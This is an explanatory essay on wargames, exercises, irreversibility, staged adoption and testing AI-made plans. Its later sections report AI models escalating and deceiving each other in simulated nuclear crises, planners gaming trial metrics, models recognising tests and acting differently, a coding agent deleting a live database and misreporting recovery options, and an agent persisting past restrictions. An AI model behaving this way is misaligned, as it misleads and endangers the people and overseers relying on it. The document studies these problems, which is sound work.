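Unlike Pam and Crimson Contagion, the US military exercise Millennium Challenge 2002 had a human opponent, who was very effective. The exercise cost about $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the Red side, which represented a country in the Persian Gulf. The American Blue side sent a fleet and issued an ultimatum.

Van Riper avoided electronic surveillance by sending orders by motorcycle courier and signalling to aircraft with lights. Red used small boats to find the fleet, then fired enough cruise missiles to overwhelm Blue's defences, sinking 16 ships, including an aircraft carrier. The Spokesman-Review reports, based on Van Riper's account, that an adjudicator ruled that the attack "wouldn't have happened" in a real war and returned all but four of the ships to the game.

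Van Riper objected more strongly to the limits the organisers then placed on Red. They told Red to expose some of its air defences and restricted how it could attack arriving troops. He gave up command of Red during the exercise and said the organisers had scripted a Blue victory.

The organisers had a reasonable case for refloating the ships. They had scheduled live troops for later stages, and General Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that reviving Blue gave the military 13 more days of experiments. But Joint Forces Command, which ran the exercise, acknowledged in its final report that it had eventually restricted Red so much that the ending was scripted. Blue's victory was therefore not evidence that its methods worked. Anderson and Dilegge (2015), in *Six Rules for Wargaming*, use the exercise to teach students how not to run a wargame, though Anderson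 had been on the Red team.

Umpires sometimes have good reason to reverse a result. In a Japanese wargame before the Battle of Midway in 1942, a lucky dice roll sank an aircraft carrier, and the umpires revived it. Rubel thinks they were right, because the type of bomber involved rarely hit ships. The planners did make a mistake when someone asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the fleet. They did not change the plan or even search more thoroughly the area an ambush would come from. The Americans did ambush the fleet, and Japan lost four carriers.

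Rubel recommends that someone with no stake in the plan analyse a game and report directly to the head of the organisation that paid for the game. Staff would then have less opportunity to remove unwelcome findings.

### Playing more than once

Most wargames happen once, so luck can determine the result. In one class at the Naval War College, a small fleet beat a larger one after rolling a one or a two on a ten-sided die five times in a row. The chance of that is:

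0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 3 in 10,000

A single game can also miss a flaw. Repeating the game helps less if the designers and experts stay the same, because they may all overlook the same thing.

In 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published the results of 24 wargames about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The designers varied conditions such as American access to bases in Japan. The invasion failed in most of the games, with heavy losses on all sides, but succeeded when Taiwan fought alone. The games help show which conditions matter most. The share of games that China lost is not the probability that it would lose a war, because the designers chose the conditions and used the same combat rules throughout.

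Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran a wargame designed much like an experiment, with 580 players. Teams faced the same crisis in one of four versions, which varied whether they could disable the enemy's nuclear command system with a cyberattack and whether their own system was vulnerable. Having the cyber weapon was more dangerous than having a vulnerable system, because it made teams more confident about attacking the enemy's nuclear forces. Vulnerability did not lead teams to use nuclear weapons first. Rubel warns that players take more risks than real commanders because nobody dies. The overall level of aggression in the game is therefore an unreliable guide to a real crisis, but this matters less when comparing the four versions if the extra risk-taking affects them all equally.

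### Do exercises improve the real response?

Few researchers have been able to test whether exercises help in an actual emergency. In 2004, Edbert Hsu and colleagues at Johns Hopkins reviewed 21 studies of training hospital staff for mass-casualty incidents, 17 of them about drills. Drills exposed problems and helped staff learn procedures, but most of the studies had serious weaknesses, and the evidence was too limited for firm conclusions.

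A better study would be slow because major incidents are rare. If researchers randomly assigned 100 hospitals to hold exercises and 100 not to, and each hospital had a 2% chance of a major incident each year, each group would have about two incidents a year, all of them different. Researchers therefore tend to measure staff knowledge or confidence after an exercise as a surrogate for how well staff would perform in a real incident.

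The organisers' own reports are hard to compare. According to a National Academies paper, the United States has no standard way to review an exercise, and worries about legal liability discourage frankness.

### Language models as players

AI models can play the same game hundreds of times without taking up experts' time. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play through simulated crises. In each run, one model controlled all eight imaginary countries, choosing from 27 actions over 14 simulated days. All five models tended to escalate, often by building up weapons, and in rare cases launched nuclear attacks.

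That experiment had no human players for comparison. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play out a crisis between the United States and China. Teams simulated by OpenAI's models broadly agreed with the human teams but differed on particular actions, and could be more aggressive. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, so running many games with one model is a poor substitute for games with many different people.

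Those models are now obsolete, but models also escalated in later experiments. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapted Rivera's design and found that all three models it tested sometimes attacked civilian targets. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games, though all-out nuclear war was rare. The models also deceived each other about their intentions, and none ever gave in.

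The design may have encouraged this behaviour. Ten of the 30 options available to Payne's models involved nuclear weapons, and such a list may affect how a model interprets the game. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) argues that many such experiments are too open-ended, whereas real exercises have fixed roles, limited actions and set rounds of decisions. It tests models in scenarios that teachers and professionals use.

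League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a game between AI players representing two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. They argue that nobody yet knows why such players escalate. The cause could be the text the models learned from, their instructions or the rules of the game. Researchers could start to separate these possible causes by changing one at a time and running each version many times, which is much easier with AI players than with human players.

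AI models did worse than people on *WGSR-Bench* (2025), a test of strategic reasoning based on wargames. Professional players scored 85.7, and the best model, DeepSeek R1, scored almost 29 points less than the weakest group of people. Current models are far more capable, so this result is a poor guide to how well they play.

### Exercises on AI crises

People have also used games to prepare for crises caused by AI. In Intelligence Rising, players lead rival governments and AI companies through several imagined years of development. Drawing on 43 games, its organisers reported in 2024 that races to build better AI made the imagined world less stable, and that players often reached international agreements but struggled to maintain them. Because the organisers wrote the game's rules, their observations can't show how likely such a race is.

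RAND, an American research institute, has run exercises in which players act as senior US officials during a wave of cyberattacks by AI agents. The players' options depended heavily on who was responsible, and they could not easily tell whether it was a foreign government, a criminal group or an AI acting on its own. Rubel thinks games can supply this kind of result, which identifies something that officials would need to know and might not be able to find out.

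The clearest practical result came from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. It held two tabletop exercises with AI companies in 2024 and used them to write a guide to sharing information about attacks on AI systems, which it published in January 2025. The guide is voluntary, and it could go unused, as Pam's bus schedule did.

Politicians and company leaders have since taken part in similar exercises. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a CSIS exercise in July in which members of Congress responded to simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure. In October, Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026) relayed an Axios report that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were rehearsing for the public and political backlash after an AI disaster,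 most likely a cyberattack that disabled banking or the internet. Such a rehearsal could improve a company's response to angry politicians without making the cyberattack less likely.

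## The Collingridge dilemma and the value of deciding in stages

Exercises and trials are useful only while people can still change their plans. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University in England, thought that people usually learn about a technology's harms later than that. Early in a technology's life, they could easily change it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and by the time the harms are clear, control has become "costly and slow". He described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it became known as the Collingridge dilemma.

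Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but nobody could predict the effects cars would have on air quality, oil supplies and social life. Decades later the effects were obvious, but the car had become what Collingridge called entrenched. Other technologies had come to depend on it, so changing it meant changing them too.

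Studying a new technology more closely helps only up to a point. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, new technologies are still changing, and their effects become evident only as people deploy them widely and build them into social and economic life.

### Choices that are easy to correct

Collingridge did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem, so he advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly, survive without great loss and correct at little expense. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, explain that this favours many small units over a few large ones, and low fixed costs when nobody knows what a correction would cost. Collingridge's warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He applied them to nuclear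 power, prefabricated tower blocks, irrigation schemes and the space shuttle.

Flexibility usually costs more. Suppose a power company expects demand to grow by 1,000 megawatts. It can build one large plant for $1 billion or add small plants one at a time for $1.3 million per megawatt. If demand grows as expected, the small plants cost $1.3 billion. If it grows by only 300 megawatts, the company can stop after spending $390 million. The small plants are cheaper on average unless the chance of full growth is above 67%.

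Croy's main objection is based on the company's need to estimate that chance. If people know as little about a new technology as Collingridge claimed, they can't tell how much flexibility is worth buying. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. Croy also thinks that a less flexible approach can be reasonable when a problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS. He recommends developing some options that are easy to correct, without requiring every technology to be.

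Croy adds that ignorance is rarely complete. People in 1990 could predict the effects of electric cars much better than people in 1908 could predict the effects of cars.

### Foreseen harms and withdrawn technologies

People did foresee the harm in some cases, such as leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). With lead, the obstacle was partly that the wrong experts had the most influence. Genus and Stirling describe how one leading authority's findings in the 1930s determined a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Collingridge knew of this problem and wanted experts to face more criticism. Even so, regulators could not be sure which warnings would prove right.

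Governments have withdrawn entrenched technologies. Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI* points out that leaded petrol and Freon, a CFC coolant, were both eventually banned. Leaded petrol for cars took almost a century to disappear, which fits Collingridge's description of control as slow. Both bans were easier because they removed only an ingredient of a larger system, so people kept their cars and refrigerators. Removing cars from a city built around them would be much harder.

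Entrenchment therefore varies, and a regulator can ask early which parts of a technology would be hard to replace. That may be easier to predict than any harm the technology might cause.

### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Economists have worked out how much benefit people should give up to keep a choice open. Suppose a technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods but has a 20% chance of causing an irreversible loss of 100. A government can release it to everyone at once or try it on a tenth of users in the first period. The trial produces a tenth of the benefit and risks a tenth of the loss.

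| Choice | Benefit in period 1 | Expected benefit in period 2 | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy at once | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Trial that reveals any harm in time, then full release if there is none | 1 | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| Trial in which harm appears only later, then full release | 1 | 10 | 20 | −9 |

In the second case, the government cancels the technology if it proves harmful, so there is an 80% chance of the second-period benefit of 10. The ability to cancel makes the trial worth 7, compared with 0 for deploying at once or never deploying, and this difference is the option value.

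In the third case, the government learns nothing from the delay. It gives up most of the first period's benefit and then takes the full risk anyway.

Most trials fall somewhere in between. If q is the chance that the trial reveals a harm that exists, and the government goes ahead whenever it sees none, the plan is worth:

16q − 9

It has value only if q is above 56%. In the Chicago trial of the pregnancy drug DES, q would have been well below that, even with decades of follow-up.

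Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general argument in 1974, using the choice between preserving a natural area and developing it. If development can't be undone and people will learn more later, losing the option to preserve the area is a reason not to develop now, even for a planner who is indifferent to risk. Claude Henry independently showed that year that people who plan with averages and ignore what they will learn choose the irreversible option too often. He called this the irreversibility effect.

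Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In one of their examples, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one item a year forever. The item sells for $200 today. Next year the price will rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At 10% interest, building now is worth:

−1,600 + 200 × 11 = $600

If the company waits a year, it can build only if the price rises. In today's money, that plan is worth:

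0.5 × (3,000 − 1,600 ÷ 1.1) ≈ $773

The company would profit from building now, but it would do better by waiting. The same reasoning can justify delaying a technology that would probably do more good than harm.

### When waiting is the greater risk

Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. If a medicine would save lives, people who die while it is being tested don't benefit from its later release. Supporters of gene drives make a similar argument about malaria. In the two-period example, a trial that reveals harm in time is worth 7 more than immediate deployment. If holding back the technology caused a further permanent loss of more than 7, the government should deploy at once.

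The irreversibility effect can also work in the opposite direction when people choose how much of something to do. Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that expecting better information can justify either a larger or a smaller first commitment, depending on the exact shape of the benefit and cost curves.

Suppose a factory releases waste into a lake for two years. The lake will die if the total exceeds a limit, which is equally likely to be 10 or 20 tonnes, and the owner will not risk killing it. Each extra tonne of waste allows more production but adds less profit than the one before. If the owner will never learn the limit, the best plan is to release 5 tonnes each year. If scientists will measure the limit after the first year, the owner may be able to release much more in the second. If each year's profit grows with the logarithm of the waste released, the best first-year amount rises to 6.1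 tonnes, even though nobody can remove the waste. The factory then releases 3.9 or 13.9 tonnes in the second year, depending on the limit.

Expecting to know more later is therefore not always a reason to do less now, since that depends on what people will still be able to change by then.

### Acemoglu and Lensman on gradual adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this reasoning to technologies such as AI. In their mathematical model, each of many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and some sectors that have switched would then be unable to switch back. For example, they suggest that schools might be unable to stop using language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

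Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. In their numerical example, the initial chance is 20%, and a disaster that is going to happen takes 20 years to arrive on average. After t quiet years, the remaining chance is:

0.2 × e^(−t/20) ÷ (0.2 × e^(−t/20) + 0.8)

This comes to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. A sector should switch when its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from a disaster, so the least dangerous sectors switch first. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, the last sector should switch after about 40 years. If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, the last sector should switch after almost 60 years.

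A better technology justifies more delay for two reasons. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that misuse does more damage as the technology becomes more capable. Rapid growth also puts more of the technology's total benefit in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses relatively little of it. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption.

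Without regulation, companies switch too early because they bear only part of the damage. A government could correct this with a tax on use that reflects the risk in each sector. It could also let low-risk sectors adopt freely and make the others wait.

The 40- and 60-year figures are illustrative. Acemoglu and Lensman took the median estimate from a survey of AI experts, about a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe, and doubled it to include lesser disasters. They urge caution in interpreting their conclusions. The case for delay also rests on their assumption that society learns about the danger at the same rate however many sectors adopt the technology.

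### Gans on learning from use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes that assumption. In Gans's model, people discover harm only by using AI, and the chance of discovering it in the first of two periods equals the share of potential users who have adopted AI. Gans contrasts this with "lab learning", in which researchers can find the harm without anyone adopting AI.

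Suppose AI produces a benefit of 10 a period if everyone uses it and has a 28% chance of also causing damage of 40 a period. With no prospect of learning, nobody should adopt it, because the expected damage of 11.2 exceeds the benefit. The table shows the best first-period choice when people can learn, and the expected value over both periods:

| How people learn | If they can stop using AI | If adoption is permanent |
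|---|---|---|
| Only from use | Everyone adopts: 6.0 | 43% adopt: 0.3 |
| A laboratory always finds any harm during the first period | Nobody adopts yet: 7.2 | Nobody adopts yet: 7.2 |

These figures come from the payoffs in Gans's model, because some formulas printed in the January 2024 draft don't match them.

If people can learn whether AI is harmful only by using it, and can still stop, full adoption produces an expected loss of 1.2 in the first period. But they then know whether it is harmful, and there is a 72% chance of gaining 10 in the second period. If adoption is permanent, this experiment is much less attractive because the first adopters will continue to suffer any harm.

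Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman mainly about where knowledge comes from. Laboratories can test many physical products before release, and governments already require this for medicines. Gans thinks such tests are less reliable when people change their behaviour in response to AI. For example, a short classroom study might show that AI makes students less motivated but miss the benefits of personal tutoring over several years.

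But learning from use doesn't always require many users. A harm that affects one person in 1,000 will probably appear in a trial of 3,000 people, and giving the product to 300 million others adds little information about it. Gans's argument for faster adoption is strongest for harms that appear only at large scale, appear soon after release, and stop when people stop using AI. If a harm takes a long time to appear, faster adoption mainly increases the number of people exposed before anyone notices.

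### A waiting period for new AI models

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed a legally required delay to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). After developing a much more capable model, a company would have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could extend the wait.

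In the two-period example, a delay is valuable only if it produces information in time for people to act on it. Amodei's plan includes outside tests, independent evaluators inside companies and government power to block dangerous training, so a bad result could change what happens next. Testers might discover within 90 days that a model deceives its users or helps with cyberattacks, but they would be much less likely to discover its long-term effects on society. Some problems might also appear only when the model does AI research, the use that companies would have to postpone.

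Anthropic has promised to try a voluntary 14-day wait. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment.

Some critics think these delays are far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model from the same forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days. The delay is short because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. Gould and Bostock note that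 Amodei had earlier said that an extra year or two would be enough to greatly reduce the risk.

Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development while governments negotiate an international slowdown. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) also thinks slowing down is not enough. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. If that outcome would be permanent, waiting risks an irreversible loss, and the size and likelihood of that loss matter as much as the danger of going ahead.

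David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, objects that Amodei's plan already goes too far. He called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and smaller competitors can't (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). This objection applies more to the proposed audits and risk assessments than to the waiting period, which would affect only companies that build frontier models.

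According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks had argued in September for relying on product liability instead of requiring government approval. Liability would make companies pay for more of the damage they cause, as Acemoglu and Lensman's tax is also meant to do. Liability works best when courts can identify who caused the harm and the company can afford to compensate the victims. It gives a company less reason to avoid a disaster that would cost more than everything it owns.

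## How far trial runs can check plans made by AI

AI models now help design drugs, change software and draft economic policies. People who receive such a plan can estimate how much a trial would reveal by asking how soon the plan's effects would appear, whether anyone could undo them, and whether a trustworthy simulation exists. The table applies these questions to four kinds of plan.

| | Software change | Drug candidate | Economic policy | Self-spreading organism |
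|---|---|---|---|---|
| When do effects appear? | Minutes to weeks | Hours to decades | Months to decades | Months for its spread, years for effects on other species |
| Can people undo them? | Usually, but not a data leak | They can stop treatment, but some harm is permanent | They can repeal a law, but not everything people did because of it | Probably not |
| Is there a trustworthy simulation? | Often, using a copy of the system | Only for some questions, such as how fast the body absorbs the drug | Mainly for small changes similar to past ones | Not for its long-term effects in the wild |
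| What would a trial reveal? | Crashes, errors and slow answers | Benefits, and common side effects that appear early | Effects on the people who take part | In cages, whether it works; in the open, how it spreads |
| What is left to judgement? | Rare triggers and slow changes in how people use the product | Rare or late harms | Effects on wages, prices and taxes once everyone takes part | Whether to make the first release |

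A 2025 report on rentosertib, a drug for scarred lungs, shows the limits of an early drug trial. Insilico Medicine had used AI to help choose the drug's target and design the molecule. The trial lasted 12 weeks, and 54 of its 71 patients took the drug. A side effect that harms one patient in 100 had only a 42% chance of appearing at least once among those 54, and one that takes a year to develop could not have appeared in 12 weeks.

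An economic trial can mislead because participants compete with everyone else. In 2013 Bruno Crépon and colleagues reported on a French scheme that helped young graduates find work. They had randomly varied the share of job seekers offered help across 235 areas. The scheme helped participants find stable jobs, but partly at the expense of other job seekers nearby. A comparison within one town would have overstated the scheme's benefit, because the scheme also made the control group worse off.

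Parts of the same plan can also differ in whether they can be undone. A company that merges two customer databases can undo the merger until the new system emails every customer, so it can try the merger first and have people review the email before the system sends it.

### Dry runs, undo and damage limits

An AI agent carries out a plan one action at a time, so people can check individual actions. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe an early system for doing this and argue that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than the code that would produce it. They accept that checking the process may be better for some work, such as an audit report.

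Suppose a company asks an agent to remove duplicate customers from a database. It has four ways to make this safer:

- In a dry run, the software lists the records it would delete but leaves them in place.
- In a sandbox, the agent works on an isolated copy, and staff check whether past orders are still attached to the right customers.
- With an undo function, the agent changes the real database, but staff can restore the earlier version.
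- With a damage limit, the company restricts what a mistake can affect, for example by giving the agent no access to payments or email.

Patil and colleagues describe two ways to undo a change to a database. The database can keep the change provisional until someone approves it, which guarantees that it can be undone but slows the system down. Alternatively, a language model can write a second command to reverse the one that made the change. This lets other users keep working, but the second command may be wrong. Their software tests it by running both commands on a small imitation of the database. The model also creates the imitation, so the same misunderstanding may affect both the second command and the test.

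Undoing a change becomes less useful with time. If staff discover after six months that some of the "duplicates" were different people, restoring the old database would erase six months of new orders. People also need to know in advance which actions they can reverse, and an agent may be wrong about that. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database, then told the customer that a rollback would not work. The customer tried one anyway and recovered the data.

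### Models that predict consequences

An agent can use a model to predict the effects of an irreversible action before taking it. Hyungjoo Chae and colleagues reported in 2025 that general-purpose language models were poor at predicting how a web page would change after a click. A model they trained on records of such changes helped an agent choose better actions.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a larger use of this idea. The company used 120,000 records of employees' work with coding agents based on GPT-5.4 to predict how agents based on GPT-5.5 would behave. To keep the new model away from live systems, OpenAI had another language model simulate the responses of files, programs and networks.

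At first, the simulated records passed as real in only 11.6% of comparisons. After OpenAI gave the simulator the relevant code, the original record and examples of earlier responses, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge were guessing. A realistic response can still be wrong. As a further check, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.4 itself and found rates of misbehaviour close to those in real use.

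OpenAI also simulates ordinary conversations. It takes recent ones, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. The company recorded predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, so these were real forecasts, unlike the reanalysis of the Sleipner platform. Across the models it studied, including some it analysed after release, the typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, for example, the estimate might be 15. The largest errors were roughly ten times as large.

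OpenAI acknowledges that the method misses rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The method also replays what people wrote to an older model, and people may use a more capable model differently. It regenerates one reply at a time, so it can't show how years of use would change someone.

### Plans that exploit the check

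People normally use a trial to find out whether a plan works. If they also use the results to train or select an AI planner, the planner may learn to produce plans that pass trials for the wrong reasons.

Suppose a hospital scores plans by how much they shorten the wait for a first appointment over six months. An AI that searches thousands of plans may find one that moves staff away from follow-up care. First appointments come sooner, but the harm to existing patients appears after the trial ends. As with the optimiser's curse, the search can cause this without any intent to deceive. Scoring plans by expert approval instead would favour persuasive ones, and the Stanford experiment showed how much an idea's appeal on paper can differ from its results.

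The hospital can reduce this problem by keeping some measures out of the score and testing the winning plan again at a new site, as long as the planner can't use the results to try again.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may also behave differently because it can tell it is being tested. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in 12 models using 746 records of chats and agents' work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about every record, such as whether someone needed the output or only wanted to score it.

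If the researchers picked one test record and one real record at random, a model that couldn't tell them apart would rate the test record as more test-like half the time. The 12 models did so between 76% and 89% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. The style of the model that produced a record also affected the ratings, so the exact scores depend on how researchers choose the records.

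These scores show what models can do when asked directly. Models can also notice a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models it studied, a simple statistical method could tell test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activity. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had significant rates of evaluation awareness and did not always put that awareness into words. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested.

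The evidence is mixed on whether models act on the knowledge that they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several experiments. In one, adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. In another, such changes had little or no effect on open-weight models' answers. The possibility alone makes a good result harder to interpret. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

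More realistic tests are harder for a model to recognise as tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of OpenAI's simulated ones and almost 100% of several traditional tests. OpenAI could make its simulations this realistic because it had over a million real conversations to copy, but nobody has similar records of an AI running a country's tax system. Models can also cause harm by mistaking a real situation for a test. In the 2026 cybersecurity tests, some models attacked real systems that they took for simulated ones.

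### Predictions nobody can check

For effects that would take decades to appear, people could ask an AI model for a forecast instead of running a trial. They would then have to decide whether to trust the forecast.

Developers can train a model to predict next month's unemployment by comparing its answers with the official figures, but they can't do this for unemployment in 2076. A model that is good at short forecasts may also be good at long ones, but nobody can confirm this in time to use the long forecasts. Testing the model on the past helps a little, but the years from 1900 to 2025 contain only five separate 25-year periods, and its training data may cover all of them.

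Alignment researchers use the term "inaccessible information" for knowledge that a model may have but that people can neither check nor reliably get it to report. Some of it concerns the present. For example, a model might predict what a patient will say in a survey without being able or inclined to report whether the patient is really getting better.

Training can make it harder to tell which models to trust on questions people can't check. Suppose people reward models for correct answers when they can check the answers and for plausible ones when they can't. One model might learn to report its best estimate, and another might learn to give whatever answer its trainers would accept. Both would do equally well on the questions people can check, so these results can't show which model to trust about 2076. Asking several models doesn't solve this problem if developers trained them all the same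 way.

Researchers might eventually distinguish the two by examining the models' internal workings. Until then, a long-range forecast is most useful when it comes with reasons people can check, such as the chemical mechanism behind the early warning about CFCs.

### Can weaker systems provide practice?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people will get only one attempt at building an AI system that could overpower them, because if they fail to make it safe, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.

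In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) accepts that people can learn from weaker systems but doubts they will learn enough. People can safely experiment only on systems that can't kill everyone, so every lesson has to carry over to a system that can. How someone handles ten dollars is poor evidence of how they would handle a billion, because they might think only the billion was worth stealing.

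Yudkowsky also warns that the means of correcting errors can fail. In 1982, engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars an update to protect its battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the lander's antenna, so the lander could not receive a correction.

*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) responds to an earlier version of the argument. Christiano agrees that there will be a first critical attempt, but expects researchers to learn a lot from experiments before it. For example, they can create small-scale examples of alignment failures and study how an AI might learn to deceive its developers. He also expects developers to keep training their systems as capability gradually increases, so the systems would not have to go from safe to dangerous conditions in a single jump. His main worry is that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment,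 so ordinary failures may not force them to solve it in time.

OpenAI makes a related case for "iterative deployment", which means releasing a series of steadily more capable models and learning from each. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI bases this on the view that progress is continuous, and cautions that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thought the post subtly favoured releasing models unless there was overwhelming evidence of immediate danger.

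Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that some failures would be irreversible. They disagree about how much practice carries over, and several replies to Yudkowsky's 2026 post point out that this is a question of degree. To see why the degree matters, suppose a powerful system would have k fatal faults, and practice on weaker systems removes each one with probability r, independently of the others. The chance that none remains is:

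rᵏ

If trial runs catch each fault in a plan independently with probability r = 0.9, they have a 90% chance of catching every fault when there is only one, but a 35% chance when there are ten. Raising the chance for ten faults back to 90% would require r to be about 0.99. Nobody has measured r or the number of faults for plans made by AI.

Yudkowsky chose failures as his historical examples, so they can't show how often first attempts succeed. Viking 1 landed successfully on its first attempt and worked for six years. But its engineers understood the physics of landing much better than anyone understands the inner workings of an AI model, and a spacecraft can't recognise a test and behave differently. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions they leave unsettled, including what will happen before the first superhuman system is built.

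*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) gives some evidence that limited releases help. OpenAI let a limited group of staff use a model that could work alone for long periods, and the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and added a monitor that follows a whole task instead of judging each action separately. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it restored limited access.

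The same case shows why experience with earlier models may not apply to later ones. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, so their good behaviour was weak evidence of how a more persistent model would behave. OpenAI could learn from the failures because they were small enough to survive, which Yudkowsky expects will stop being true.

Continuous progress doesn't guarantee enough time to react. The German army entered France in 1940 one unit after another, as Yudkowsky notes, but France could not rebuild its defences between the arrival of the first unit and the last.

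One reply to Yudkowsky suggests that each new level of AI capability carries some risk of irreversible disaster. Preparation with weaker systems can lower that risk, depending on how long people have, how well they use the time and how closely those systems resemble the next ones. Researchers could measure part of this by recording what they expect to go wrong with each new model and later counting the serious failures they didn't predict. Many such failures would be a reason to slow down. Having few would be encouraging, but that evidence would come entirely from systems too weak to overpower anyone.

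### Asking for plans that people can try

People who ask an AI for the best plan may receive one that they have to adopt all at once. They can instead ask for a plan that is easier to test, even if it is slower or less effective. Such a plan would have:

- stages small enough that people could recover if one failed
- a way to reverse each stage, tested before the stage begins, with any irreversible steps left until last
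- early indicators, with the expected result, the date and the point at which people should stop.

Suppose an AI proposes a ten-year reorganisation of a hospital system that includes replacing five stroke units with two larger ones. Managers could first close one unit and keep its ward equipped for a year. The plan might predict that patients will get a brain scan 20 minutes sooner by the sixth month. If scans take longer, managers have a reason to stop and to doubt the AI's ten-year forecast. If the prediction is right, they learn less about year ten, but they have avoided one kind of failure.

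Someone other than the planner should choose some of the indicators, because the planner may favour ones that will look good. Indicators also need a proven link to the outcome people care about, as the CAST trial of heart drugs showed.

Carrying out a plan in stages takes longer. In a five-stage plan, a year of observation between stages adds four years. That delay may be acceptable for a hospital reorganisation but not for the response to an epidemic.

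A trial run can also make a good plan look bad. In 2014 Stephen Morris and colleagues compared two reorganisations of stroke care in England. London planned to send all stroke patients to specialist units, while Greater Manchester sent only those who arrived within four hours of their first symptoms. Deaths fell more in London than in the rest of England, but the fall in Greater Manchester was no greater than elsewhere. A planner who had tested only the partial version might have rejected the full one.

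Some plans can't be carried out in stages. Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on a single morning in September 1967, because drivers could not switch a few at a time. The government limited the possible damage by temporarily lowering speed limits.
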